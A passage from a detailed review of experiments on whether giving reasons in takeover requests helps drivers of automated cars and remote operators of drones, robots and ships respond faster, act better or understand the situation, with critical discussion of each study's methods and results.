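Nine seconds was too long for these drivers, but those in the experiment by Wiehr and colleagues liked a notice that came 15 seconds before the request. The wording may explain the difference. With "Attention please", drivers were asked to watch the road at once but were not told how long they would have to wait. The 15-second notice included the number of seconds, and drivers could continue their game until the beep.

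If the warning included an explanation, the driver could use the gap before the request to hear the reason, look for the hazard and get ready. At 160 words per minute, about 13 words fit into 5 seconds and 18 into 7. But Zhang and colleagues didn't include a reason in either message, so 5 to 7 seconds may not be the best gap for a warning that contains one.

The first stage can also be useful when the system isn't sure it will need help. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the car asked drivers to monitor the road before a possible takeover request. These drivers took over faster, and stayed further from a collision, than drivers who got only the takeover request. Such a message could easily include a reason. For example, "Watch the red car, it may cut in" would direct the driver's attention without implying that a takeover is certain.

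### How much notice is possible?

In 30 seconds, a car travels about 420 metres at 50 km/h and a kilometre at 120 km/h. Whether it can detect a problem that far ahead depends on the cause. The table gives rough estimates, partly based on examples from Wiehr and colleagues.

| Cause | How the system could know in advance | Likely notice |
|---|---|---|
| The road leaves the area where the automation works | Map | Minutes |
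| Roadworks or a traffic jam | Map and traffic reports | Minutes, if the reports are current |
| A drone's battery is running down | Battery level and rate of use | Minutes |
| An erratic driver further ahead | Messages from other cars | Perhaps half a minute |
| A nearby driver runs a red light | Its own sensors | A few seconds at most |
| A sensor fails suddenly | No advance signs | None |

The first car to meet an erratic driver will get almost no notice, but it can warn the cars behind it. Wiehr and colleagues point out that the warning works only if enough drivers agree to let their cars share data. The planning software described earlier, which simulates what the car is about to do, can't make up for information the car never receives.

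The causes that systems can predict best, such as roadworks, often need the least explanation because the driver will see them anyway. The driver can't see a sudden radar failure, but the car may have time for only two words, such as "Radar failed". The rest of the explanation has to go on the screen or come later.

The drone in the wind is a better case for an early explanation, because wind usually builds gradually. If the wind has been rising for two minutes, the system could warn the controller before the drone becomes unstable: "Wind rising, the drone may soon have to descend." The controller would already be thinking about the wind when the request came, and would be less likely to blame the mountain.

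An early explanation can be out of date by the time the operator has to act. The erratic red car may turn off, or the wind may drop just as a propeller fails. The system should repeat the reason in a word or two when it makes the request ("Take over, roadworks"), and say if the reason has changed. If the danger has passed, it should cancel the notice, or the operator will keep waiting for a request that never comes. Predictions made further ahead are also less certain and probably cause more false alarms, which could teach people to ignore the warnings.

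### Reasons that come afterwards

Some studies compare explanations given before and after an event, but they mostly ask people what they think of the car. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated car that drove itself throughout and never asked them to take over. On each drive, the car did three unexpected things, such as changing its route or pulling over for a police vehicle. It explained them 7 seconds beforehand on one drive and within a second afterwards on another. On a third drive, it gave the reason and then asked for permission to act, and on a fourth it explained nothing.

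People gave higher trust ratings when the explanation came before the action than when it came afterwards (p = .018) or not at all (p = .013). When the researchers averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation (p = .482). This suggests that an explanation raises trust only if it comes early enough for people to expect the action. Ratings of anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between the drives.

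People also liked the car better with early explanations than with none. The paper concludes that they preferred early explanations to late ones too, but this isn't among the significant comparisons it reports. Each type of explanation was used with a different set of events, so some of the differences may be due to the events themselves. For example, people may have found it more reasonable to slow down for an oversized vehicle than to change lanes around a stopped truck.

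When the car asked for permission, people had more control, but their trust ratings didn't improve. They also rated the car as less intelligent than when it explained its plan and then carried it out. Du and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the car couldn't decide for itself. A software agent that asks for approval at every step could give the same impression, although approval matters more when the user can't undo the action.

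For reasons given after a takeover request, Du and colleagues point to a simulator experiment from 2018. Forty drivers went through three takeovers whose causes were more or less obvious, and half of them were told the reasons. The results depend on which attitude the researchers measured:

- *Trust* did not improve overall. Among drivers who received reasons, it fell after a takeover caused by roadworks.
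- *Acceptance* of the car was equally high in both groups, before and after the drive.
- *Understanding* improved, in the sense that drivers who received reasons felt more strongly that they understood the system and why it had asked them to take over.

The drivers may have trusted the car less after the roadworks because they learned that it couldn't manage something they considered ordinary, which would make their lower trust sensible. To find out whether late explanations improve safety, researchers would have to test whether drivers respond better the next time the same problem occurs.

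In the first seconds after a takeover, the operator is still busy steadying the car or drone, so the system should speak only if the operator seems to have misunderstood the situation. If a drone operator starts to fly higher, for example, "Wind is stronger higher up" could still prevent the mistake. The full explanation, including the wind speed and flight history, can wait until the drone is stable.

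### Speaking now, later or not at all

People who aren't about to take control don't need every explanation immediately. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested this with 41 passengers in a virtual-reality simulation of a fully automated car. They watched the road, used a phone with occasional breaks or watched a video on it without breaks. One version of the car's voice assistant spoke immediately about every event. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

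The researchers decided in advance when the selective assistant would speak. It announced an emergency vehicle immediately. If passengers were using a phone, it waited before telling them that they would arrive late or that their drop-off point was blocked. It did not mention a pedestrian crossing the road if the passenger was already watching.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Always speaks at once | Selective |
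|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interrupting | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Passengers found the selective assistant much less disruptive, but also less useful because it said nothing about some events. When it only delayed a message, they found the timing more appropriate and the information about as useful as before. When it said nothing about the pedestrian, its usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39, and passengers found its behaviour no more appropriate.

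Small differences in these ratings need some caution, because the rest of the ride can produce a difference of half a point. Both assistants gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same time, yet passengers rated the selective one as slightly more interrupting (2.46 against 1.90). The overall reduction in interruption is about three times as large as that difference.

Some passengers disliked silence because they couldn't tell whether the car had noticed the pedestrian. Others saw no need for the car to describe what was in front of them. People who had trusted automated cars more before the experiment were much more favourable to the selective assistant. Hamid and colleagues also report that some passengers wanted only a short acknowledgement. A message such as "Pedestrian seen" might therefore reassure someone without interrupting them for long.

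An urgent takeover request can't wait 20 seconds for a convenient moment, but the details behind it often can, and so can some requests that aren't urgent. A software agent that needs permission to delete a folder could wait to ask until the user finishes writing a message, as long as it deletes nothing in the meantime. Before asking, it should check that the question still applies, because the user may have moved the files.

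## Do explanations help drivers take over?

Drivers usually prefer a takeover request that gives a reason, but they don't necessarily respond better to it. An explanation could help them respond faster, handle the situation better or understand it better, but these effects don't always occur together. In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner. But their awareness did little to help predict takeover time once the analysis included another factor.

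Few experiments have compared takeover requests with and without explanations. They give little reason to expect that explanations make takeovers faster, and only weak evidence that they make them better. The most interesting benefit appeared several requests later, when the car failed to request a takeover that was needed.

### Do drivers respond faster?

An early experiment seems to show that drivers take over more slowly when the car gives a reason. Walch, Lange and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomous Driving*, had 30 people watch videos while a simulated car drove itself at 80 km/h towards a bank of fog. To keep their attention on the videos, the researchers asked questions about them and offered a prize for the most correct answers. On some drives, the car gave only the instruction "Caution: Take over the wheel", in speech and on the screen, 4 or 6 seconds before it reached the fog. On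 others, it first warned "Caution: Fog", also in speech and on the screen, 6 seconds before the fog, then gave the instruction 2 seconds later.

Drivers touched the wheel after 1.75 seconds on average across all the drives, and significantly later when a message explaining the fog came before the request to take over. However, timing started at the first message, so on the drives with the explanation it started two seconds before the request.

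The paper concludes that drivers can take over within three seconds. If the average for the drives with the explanation was no more than that, then given the overall average of 1.75 seconds, the delay was less than two seconds. That would mean drivers who had been told about the fog took over sooner after the instruction than the others did. Many drivers in the experiment didn't grab the wheel as soon as they heard "fog", which isn't surprising, because they hadn't yet been asked to.

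*Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation* (Forster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2017) reports a seemingly opposite result. Its 17 drivers read a magazine while a simulated car travelled at 130 km/h towards a place where yellow lane markings appeared beside the white ones. The car announced the problem 20 seconds ahead. Each driver did this twice, once with two short tones and once with the same tones followed by the spoken message "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon", which took 3.5 seconds in German.

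| Average time from the announcement | Tones only | Tones and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s |
| Magazine put away, both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s |

Only the two middle differences were statistically significant. The sentence got drivers ready to drive about two to three seconds earlier, and they had usually heard all of it by then. It didn't make them look up sooner, because the tones had already done that.

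This result is better evidence for using speech than for giving reasons. The windscreen display showed that the lane was unclear in both versions, so the voice only saved drivers from reading it, and the spoken sentence also asked them to take over. Gripping the wheel earlier may not have made drivers safer either, since those who heard only the tones still switched off the automation with about 10 seconds to spare.

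The improvement came entirely from drivers who heard only the tones on their first drive. Those who started with speech were about as fast when they later heard only the tones. Practice could explain this if it helped about as much as speech did, because it would add to the benefit of speech in the first group and offset the loss of speech in the second. Alternatively, drivers who had heard the sentence once may have known what the tones meant the next time, so the explanation would have kept helping after it was removed. Each driver took over only twice, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

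*Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that giving a reason saves time. The study tested 31 drivers aged 21 to 26, who had no secondary task. They got a message when the simulated car was 103 metres from an accident, which the researchers treated as a time budget of 7 seconds. One message was "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions", and another left out the accident. Two more had the same structure but described the loss ("not slowing down = more collisions").

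Drivers braked or steered 0.88 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident (p = .02). Describing a loss instead of a gain did not significantly affect how quickly they responded (p = .58), but drivers found the loss messages less convincing and rated them about half a point more irritating on a five-point scale.

The 0.88-second figure is doubtful. According to the paper's description of the procedure, when the message didn't mention the accident, the experimenter pressed the brake as it appeared, to imitate a car slowing down by itself, so those drivers had less need to brake. The analysis also seems to treat the 124 drives as if each had a different driver. The time budget varied too, because the car travelled at between 40 and 55 km/h. At 40 km/h, drivers had more than 9 seconds.

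Xie and Yuan (2024) also report faster responses in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*. Twenty drivers heard "please take over immediately" less than 6 seconds before a simulated car reached roadworks. The simplest dashboard showed information such as nearby traffic and a map. A second version also explained the car's behaviour and the hazard ahead, and a third added a recommended action. Average reaction times were 5.02, 4.48 and 4.21 seconds, respectively.

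But the drivers apparently used the three dashboards in that order, so practice alone could explain the 0.81-second improvement. In the 2019 meta-analysis, practice made drivers about one second faster by their second takeover.

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of a specific message much more precisely, though not while people were driving. The 45 participants watched videos of a car on an empty road and pressed one of two buttons to change its lane or speed. Before each task, a coloured cue appeared for three-quarters of a second. The cue was either informative, showing whether the task would involve the lane or the speed, or uninformative, showing only that a task was coming.

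Participants responded in 585 milliseconds after an informative cue and 628 milliseconds after an uninformative one. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.2 metres in that 43-millisecond difference. Fewer than one response in 100 was wrong with either cue, and the error rates didn't differ significantly.

On half of the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a German word, to imitate an interruption such as a phone call. Berger and colleagues expected this to reduce or even reverse the benefit of the informative cue, because people who prepare for one task and then switch to another may suppress the first, which makes it harder to return to. The benefit shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Participants were also slower at the word task after an informative cue (787 milliseconds, compared with 756), probably because they were already preparing for the lane or speed task.

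Berger and colleagues recommend informative cues and suggest that cars block phone calls during a takeover. Both seem sensible, but their cue was closer to an instruction than a reason. It indicated what kind of action to prepare, but not why anyone had to take over.

Together, these experiments don't show that the reason itself makes drivers respond faster. The clearest improvements come when drivers hear the message as well as see it, or know which kind of action to prepare. There is also no good evidence that a short reason slows drivers down, as long as it doesn't delay the instruction to take over.

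### Do they drive better?

An explanation could help drivers choose a better manoeuvre even if they respond no sooner, but most of these experiments barely measured that. Forster and colleagues measured only reaction times and opinions, and their drivers had nothing on the road to avoid. Some of Walch's drives had a broken-down car or a sharp curve 50 metres into the fog. On these drives, about 57 to 63 percent of drivers braked within ten seconds when they had been told about the fog, compared with 50 to 57 percent when they hadn't. With 30 drivers, the difference is one to four people.

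Walch and colleagues had expected the reason to help in the dangerous scenes, partly because of Koo's results. They suggest that it didn't because drivers could already see the fog. Even so, 17 of the 30 preferred the version with the reason. (The paper gives this as 58.67 percent, which must be a misprint, because the three percentages then add up to 102.)

An explanation could have helped drivers more at the curve than at the broken-down car. They could recognise the broken-down car from about 190 metres away, but the curve became visible only at about 30 metres, a distance covered in 1.35 seconds at 80 km/h. They were also less confident that they had handled the curve safely, rating their confidence 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.47 for the broken-down car. The message "Caution: Fog" gave the true reason for the request but didn't mention the curve, and knowing about it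 would have changed how they drove. Walch and colleagues suggest that a car could add such information from its map.

In Xie and Yuan's experiment, 60 percent of takeovers succeeded with the simplest dashboard, 80 percent with an added explanation and 90 percent with both an explanation and a recommended action. The share of drivers who braked fell from 30 to 15 and then 5 percent. These are the largest improvements in any of the experiments, but they have the same problem with practice as the reaction times. With 20 drivers, the difference between 80 and 90 percent is only two people. Xie and Yuan conclude that a recommended action helps drivers with less than five years' experience but adds little for others. This is plausible, but each group had only ten drivers.

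A 2018 experiment by Wright and colleagues is more encouraging. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, describe it as a comparison of three spoken messages for young drivers:

- "take over control"
- "crosswalk ahead"
- "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians"

Drivers who heard "crosswalk ahead" were more likely to avoid a crash than those who heard either of the other two warnings. The phrase is short and indicates where to look but not what to do. The more specific warning did worse even though it contains the same words, possibly because the longer message took up time the drivers needed.

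An improvement in safety is hard to detect with so few people. Suppose that 10 percent of drivers crash after a plain request and 5 percent after one that gives a reason, a very valuable improvement. Researchers would need about 430 drivers in each group, each doing one takeover, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. None of the experiments in this section had nearly that many. Researchers can use fewer people if they make crashes more common or use measures such as the distance to the obstacle, though such measures can conflict.

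Giving drivers a reason for the request may well improve takeovers, especially when it directs them to something they would otherwise miss. The evidence is too weak to show how often or by how much.

### Do they understand the situation better?

*Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness* (Fu, Zou and Tan, 2024) compared four kinds of takeover request in Level 3 driving: no explanation, the reason ("why"), the outcome ("what"), and both. The type of request significantly affected situation awareness and takeover performance, and drivers improved most when they got both the reason and the outcome.

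This design is better than comparing a full explanation with nothing, because it tests each part on its own. As in Koo's study, the combination did best, which suggests that the reason is more useful when drivers also know what follows from it. Fu and colleagues also report that men benefited more than women from the reason alone, and that the effects differed among less experienced drivers. Subgroup findings often fail to replicate, so giving men and women different messages would be premature.

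Xie and Yuan paused their simulation before, during and after the takeover to ask drivers about the situation. Drivers scored highest on understanding and prediction when they had seen both the explanation and the recommended action. This method normally uses questions with right and wrong answers, but Xie and Yuan used a five-point scale. The order in which drivers saw the dashboards could again explain some of the improvement.

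The online studies by Colley and Avetisyan are less encouraging, because people may have scored better only when the message contained some of the answers.

These results are compatible if an explanation mainly makes drivers aware of what it mentions. A driver who hears "sharp curve" knows about the curve, but not whether a motorcycle is in the next lane. An explanation can probably make drivers more aware of the cause of a request, which could be enough to prevent the wrong manoeuvre. There is much less evidence that it makes them more aware of everything else, so they still need time to look around.

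### What drivers learn for the next time

Explanations can also teach drivers what the car can't do. This is most useful when the car reaches a limit without detecting it and so never asks the driver to take over. In an experiment published in February 2026, Matsuo and colleagues tested whether drivers who had heard explanations earlier would take over without being asked.

The simulated Level 3 car drove at 80 km/h and couldn't handle curves with a radius of less than 230 metres or fog that cut visibility to below 40 metres. Many of the test roads had both fog and a curve, but only one of the two was severe enough to cause a takeover request. A driver could easily blame the wrong one, much as the drone controller may blame the mountain.

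The 45 drivers, aged 22 to 28, were divided into three groups of 15. All of them got requests 10 seconds before the car reached its limit, but with different messages:

- *No cause:* "Take over! Take over!"
- *Cause:* "Thick fog, take over!" or "Sharp curve, take over!", each said twice within 4 seconds.
- *Cause and reason:* the same request, followed later by a 10-second explanation. After fog, the voice said that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and other vehicles when it can't see more than 40 metres ahead.

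The longer explanation began 5 seconds after the driver switched the automation back on, usually more than half a minute after the takeover. It therefore could not have helped or distracted the driver during the takeover it explained.

All the drivers had read about both limits in a manual before they started. They drove 13 stretches of road, eight of which led to a request. On the 14th, the car approached a curve with a radius of 150 metres in clear weather, and the request failed. The automation switched off at its limit without a spoken warning, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

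The group that had heard the reasons was the only one in which most drivers took over before the automation switched off. This group also took over significantly earlier than the group that had never heard a cause (p = .005), and it had the fewest collisions. Collisions differed significantly across the three groups (p = .044), but this test doesn't show which groups differed.

Afterwards, drivers read descriptions of the first 13 stretches and said whether the car could have driven each one by itself. The median score was 9 out of 13 for drivers who had heard no cause, 12 for those who had heard the cause and 13 for those who had also heard the reason. All three differences were significant. Drivers with higher scores tended to take over earlier on the last stretch, but the correlation was modest (0.35). The extra messages didn't significantly affect how demanding drivers found the experiment.

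Unlike the 2018 experiment on late explanations, this one tested what drivers actually knew, and then whether they acted on it.

It's less clear which part of the explanation drivers learned from. Each explanation repeated the car's limit as a number, and road signs in the simulator showed how sharp the curves were. A driver who had heard "230 metres" four times could read "150" on the sign and realise that the car was about to fail. The written test used the same kinds of numbers. So drivers may have benefited from being reminded of the limit rather than from learning that sharp curves make lanes hard to recognise. A fourth group that heard only the limit would have helped distinguish these two effects.

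Drivers who heard both the cause and the reason seemed to take over earlier on the last stretch than drivers who heard only the cause, but the difference wasn't quite significant (p = .070). Hearing the cause alone improved test scores but didn't make drivers take over significantly earlier than hearing no cause (p = .564). To take over earlier, drivers may need to know both that curves are a problem and how sharp a curve has to be to cause one.

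Drivers may find this lesson harder to use on real roads. Drivers in the experiment had no secondary task, so they could watch the signs and the icon that showed whether the automation was on. Someone reading a magazine would probably miss both. Many roads don't have signs that give a curve's radius, and people can't easily judge whether they can see 35 or 45 metres into fog. The final test came soon after the lessons and used a kind of curve drivers had already encountered, so it doesn't show how long the knowledge lasts or whether it transfers to other limits.

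Still, drivers need this kind of judgement. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that in Level 2 driving, drivers start many takeovers themselves, without a request. Matsuo and colleagues also describe a study by Zhou and colleagues (2021) in which drivers who learned the system's limits in advance took over faster and more successfully at the first takeover request. Matsuo and colleagues add that drivers tend to forget such lessons after a few requests, so they argue for repeating the explanation during normal use.

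None of this shows that giving a reason during the request helps. Matsuo and colleagues analysed the timing of takeovers only on the last stretch, where there was no request, so they can't say whether "Thick fog, take over!" produced a faster or better response than "Take over!" Their experiment supports using explanations as training, which can wait until the driver has time to listen.

### Why the results conflict

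The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect whether a reason is useful. The table compares the five that measured response times.

| Experiment | What the more informative request added | Could drivers already see the cause? | What counted as a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walch and colleagues | "Caution: Fog" before the instruction | Yes | Touching the wheel |
| Forster and colleagues | A spoken version of a message on the display | Probably not at first, about 720 metres away | Several steps, from looking up to switching off |
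| Zhang, Peng and colleagues | "An accident ahead" | Probably, 103 metres away | Braking or steering |
| Xie and Yuan | An explanation of the hazard, then advice | Probably, less than 6 seconds away | Operating the controls |
| Berger and colleagues | The kind of action to prepare | There was no cause | Pressing a button |

Drivers can touch the wheel without understanding the situation. Most of the drivers in Walch's study said they grabbed the wheel at once, and only a third tried to take in the scene first. An explanation can't improve a response that people make before thinking about it. It is more likely to help when drivers must choose between plausible actions, such as changing lanes or braking, and when the obvious choice is wrong.

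Many messages also mix a reason with an instruction, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. In 2016, for example, Borojeni and colleagues tested a bar of lights that accompanied the takeover request. Matsuo and colleagues describe it as giving information about the surroundings, such as a roadblock, and report that it led to faster reactions and more time before a possible collision. Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, classify the same lights as guidance about which way to steer. The experiment could therefore count as evidence for explaining the situation or for telling drivers what to do.

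Takeovers are also far more frequent in simulator studies than they would be on the road. Walch's drivers took over nine times in a session of about 70 minutes, not counting practice, and Berger's participants responded to 240 cues. After the first few requests, people know what the signal means and roughly what kind of problem to expect, so they learn less from an explanation. Someone whose car requests a takeover twice a year might need an explanation much more. That driver would also take far longer to learn from repeated explanations, since the eight requests in Matsuo's experiment would be spread over four years.

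Researchers could deal with some of these differences by pooling many experiments, but recent reviews have mostly pooled studies on other topics. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time* covers 51 studies and reports that alerts reduce takeover time by 64.7 percent and head-up displays by 14.8 percent. These results don't show whether including a reason in the alert helps. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* pools 19 studies of vibration and similar signals, and *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* pools 42 papers on secondary tasks. The review by Liang and colleagues compares takeover times by factors such as urgency, traffic and the channel of the request, but not by the message's content.

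The reviews that do consider content find few results to pool. Kim and colleagues cover 25 experiments on takeover interfaces. Apart from four that marked the danger with graphics over the road, they list only two in which the request included what they call additional explanations. One is Forster's experiment. The other added a symbol of hands holding a steering wheel, which shows drivers what to do but not why. *A Literature Review on Additional Semantic Information Conveyed from Driving Automation Systems* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) focuses on messages just before, during and right after a request, but it is not a meta-analysis.

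The AAA Foundation's *Human machine interfaces and vehicle automation* found that studies differed widely in how they worded and timed requests and in what they measured. A meta-analysis that grouped them all under "explanation" would average the effects of messages as different as "Caution: Fog" and "slowing down = fewer collisions", and the result would be hard to apply to either.

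## Do explanations help people who supervise drones, robots and ships?

Explanations seem to help remote operators more than they help drivers, mainly by making operators more likely to choose the right action. There is little evidence that explanations help operators act sooner.

A remote operator has more to gain from explanations because the interface is almost their only source of information. A navigator on shore can't feel the ship roll or hear the engine, as one on the bridge can, and so lacks what sailors call "ship sense". The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes workshops and simulator studies in which the lack of these sensations could make remote control feel like a game.

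Many causes are also invisible from a distance. For *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) asked 55 drone pilots to describe critical situations that had happened to them or realistically could. The pilots described 154, some involving several problems. Collisions were the most common problem (56 situations), and a camera might show the tree or power line in time. But a camera doesn't show lost signals (24 situations), hardware faults (19), battery problems (17) or software faults (15). In ten situations, the drone suddenly flew off for no apparent reason, and the system might not have been able to identify the cause either.

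Remote operators often have more responses to choose from, too, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

### Choosing what to do with a drone

Gundappa and colleagues ran the most direct test of explanations for remote operators. They recruited 400 people online, 80 for each of five versions of a takeover request. Participants didn't need experience with drones. The instructions explained the relevant facts, such as that wind is stronger at high altitude, that fog is thicker near the ground, and that a drone with a damaged propeller may need more open space to land.

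Each participant watched videos of 10 of 20 simulated flights. After 20 to 30 seconds of normal flight, a beep began a 10-second request. Then the video stopped and participants had 7 seconds to choose one of six actions: go up, down, left or right, or take one of two landing options. The researchers had used a pilot test to find scenarios that people could easily solve with only a beep, and made those harder.

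The three main versions differed in how they presented the cause:

- *Beeps:* one beep at the start of the request and another at the end.
- *Icons:* a beep, with the relevant icons highlighted in yellow.
- *Icons and speech:* the same, plus a sentence such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."

Everyone could see all ten icons, so the explanation mostly repeated what was already on the screen. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to point out the readings that matter (content selection).

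| Version | All 20 scenarios | 13 scenarios kept for the tests | 7 excluded scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps | 48.74% correct | 48.74% | about 49% |
| Icons | 51.32% | 56.86% | about 41% |
| Icons and speech | 57.32% | 67.63% | about 38% |

The paper doesn't report the last column, but it can be calculated from the other two if each scenario got about the same number of answers. The paper gives the same baseline, 48.74 percent, for all 20 scenarios and for the 13, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, the improvement on the 13 scenarios could be larger or smaller than it looks.

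On those 13 scenarios, people who got icons and speech chose correctly significantly more often than people who got only beeps or only icons (p < .01 for both). The sentence added almost 11 percentage points to the highlights, although it named the same readings. People may have been watching the camera picture and missed the highlights, or the sentence may have helped them connect one reading with the other. No group heard the sentence without highlights, so the experiment can't show whether speech would have been enough. (Knieriemen and colleagues later describe it as having compared the combination with speech alone, which is a mistake.)

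### What the excluded scenarios change

Gundappa and colleagues chose the 13 scenarios after looking at the results, and describe them as the ones in which drawing attention to the critical information improved accuracy. Picking scenarios partly because accuracy improved in them makes a test for improvement much more likely to succeed, so the p-values are weaker evidence than they appear.

There were reasons for the exclusions, however. In five of the seven excluded scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path, and it couldn't land where it was. Many participants chose to land anyway. An icon showed that landing was impossible, but the request didn't highlight or mention this because it wasn't part of the cause. In the other two scenarios, participants misunderstood the landing options or didn't know how much battery they needed to reach them.

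Gundappa and colleagues argue that the request worked in the five landing scenarios, because people noticed the fault and then made a separate mistake in deciding what to do. This is reasonable if the aim is to test whether the request conveys the cause, but asking people what the cause was would be a better test. The evaluation of *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, includes a question asking pilots what caused each drone's automation to stop.

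All 20 scenarios should count when judging whether the request helps people rescue the drone. Across all 20, the improvement from beeps to icons and speech is 8.6 percentage points, less than half of the 18.9 points on the selected scenarios. The paper reports no significance test for the full set.

The excluded scenarios also suggest that the explanation made some decisions worse, since accuracy there was about 10 points lower with icons and speech than with beeps. At face value, these figures imply that the explanation would do more harm than good on average if nearly two-thirds of emergencies were like the excluded ones. The share in the experiment was about a third, but Gundappa and colleagues warn that their scenarios aren't a representative sample of real flights, so they don't interpret the size of the improvement.

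Participants' ratings suggest the same gap between knowing the cause and knowing the solution. They felt surer that they had recognised the critical situation when they got icons and speech than when they got beeps (p < .001), but they didn't find the solution significantly more obvious (p = .112). Some asked for a hint about what to do.

For the landing scenarios, the request could be "Propeller damaged, tree ahead, can't land here." Gundappa and colleagues suggest highlighting icons relevant to the operator's next actions. Aviation offers some support for this. According to Knieriemen and colleagues, pilots under high stress do better with displays that show them what to do and which systems still work. But nobody has tested it in these drone scenarios.

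### Finding out why a robot has stopped

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied a less urgent kind of request. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. When it failed, a person had to identify the cause and choose a solution.

They tested 70 people online, after excluding ten who had made no mistakes before seeing any explanations. Each participant first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with either one of four kinds of message or no message. The shortest message named only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." A second kind added the circumstances ("because the object is hidden from view"). The other two also mentioned the last action the robot had completed, such as scanning the objects around it.

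People who were told the circumstances of a failure improved more at identifying its cause than people told only which action had failed (p = .014) or told nothing (p = .001). Being told the circumstances also helped them choose a solution, compared with getting no message (p = .007). So telling people that the robot can't find the object isn't much use unless they also learn why.

Das and colleagues conclude that the best message also includes the robot's history. The evidence for including history is weaker, because the tests they report compare messages that included it with no message at all, so the messages may have helped because of their other content.

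This experiment comes closest to testing whether explanations are more useful when the operator can't see the cause. Some failures came from the environment, such as an object out of reach, and participants could see them in pictures of the scene. Others came from the robot's hardware or software and left no visible sign. The fullest message helped people identify both kinds of cause. Compared with no message, it also made them significantly better at choosing a solution when the cause was invisible (p = .044), but none of the messages did so when the cause was visible.

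We would expect that if explanations mainly supply missing facts. But the result is tentative, because each group had only 13 to 15 people and Das and colleagues don't report testing whether the benefit differed between the two kinds of failure.

In a second study, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the messages. The researchers trained it on failures in the kitchen and used it in an office with different objects. Its text matched the correct wording 81.81 percent of the time on average. It sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, although the two problems need different solutions.

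The paper concludes that the generated messages were as effective as the ones the researchers wrote. The generated messages clearly helped people identify the cause (p < .001), but their benefit for choosing a solution fell just short of significance (p = .060), whereas the benefit of the handwritten messages was significant (p = .038). The groups were small, so the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of message doesn't show that they are equally good. The researchers also trained ten versions of the network and used the one that did best on the office failures, so a robot in a new building would probably make more mistakes.

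### Asking an underwater vehicle questions

An operator who supervises a vehicle for hours could also use explanations before anything goes wrong. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) added a chat window to the map and status table that operators use to follow autonomous underwater vehicles. Operators could type questions about the battery, faults or mission progress, and the system also sent unprompted alerts, such as "AUV1 reports battery levels below 50%".

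Sixteen people who had helped develop the original interface watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it to ask eight questions, such as what the vehicle's status was and whether its battery would last until the recovery point. Participants answered 85 percent correctly on average. Despite having worked on the original interface, they reported using the chat more often, for an average of 6.3 of the eight answers compared with 3.9 for the interface. They sometimes used both for the same answer.

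Participants who used the chat more had better situation awareness, measured by correct answers. The correlation was strong (0.72) after allowing for how much each person preferred to think in diagrams. The researchers see this as evidence that chat supports situation awareness.

But every participant had the chat, so there was no comparison group without it. The participants who were better at following the mission may have used the chat more. Participants also seem to have been able to look up answers when the experimenter asked questions, in which case the score partly measures how easily they could find a fact. For a takeover, it matters more whether the operator already knows the fact when the request comes.

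The participants' complaints are useful for designing explanations. One participant found some fault alerts too wordy and the updates too frequent, though the speed of the simulation may have contributed. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was, and the system couldn't explain. The system gave a suitable answer to 79 percent of all questions, counting misspelled ones and those it wasn't built to handle. At that rate, an operator who relies on asking would get no useful reply about one time in five.

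### Supervising ships and power plants

The best evidence from trained operators comes from experiments on the kind of transparency that Jessie Chen's model describes. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret displays from a system that helps ships avoid colliding or running aground. The displays covered 16 traffic situations and varied in how much they showed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

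Navigators had better situation awareness when they got more information, and their workload didn't increase. Heavy traffic made the task harder, but with more information they still understood the situation well, so explanations may be most valuable when there is a lot to take in. However, the navigators only had to interpret the system's behaviour and didn't have to take over the ship.

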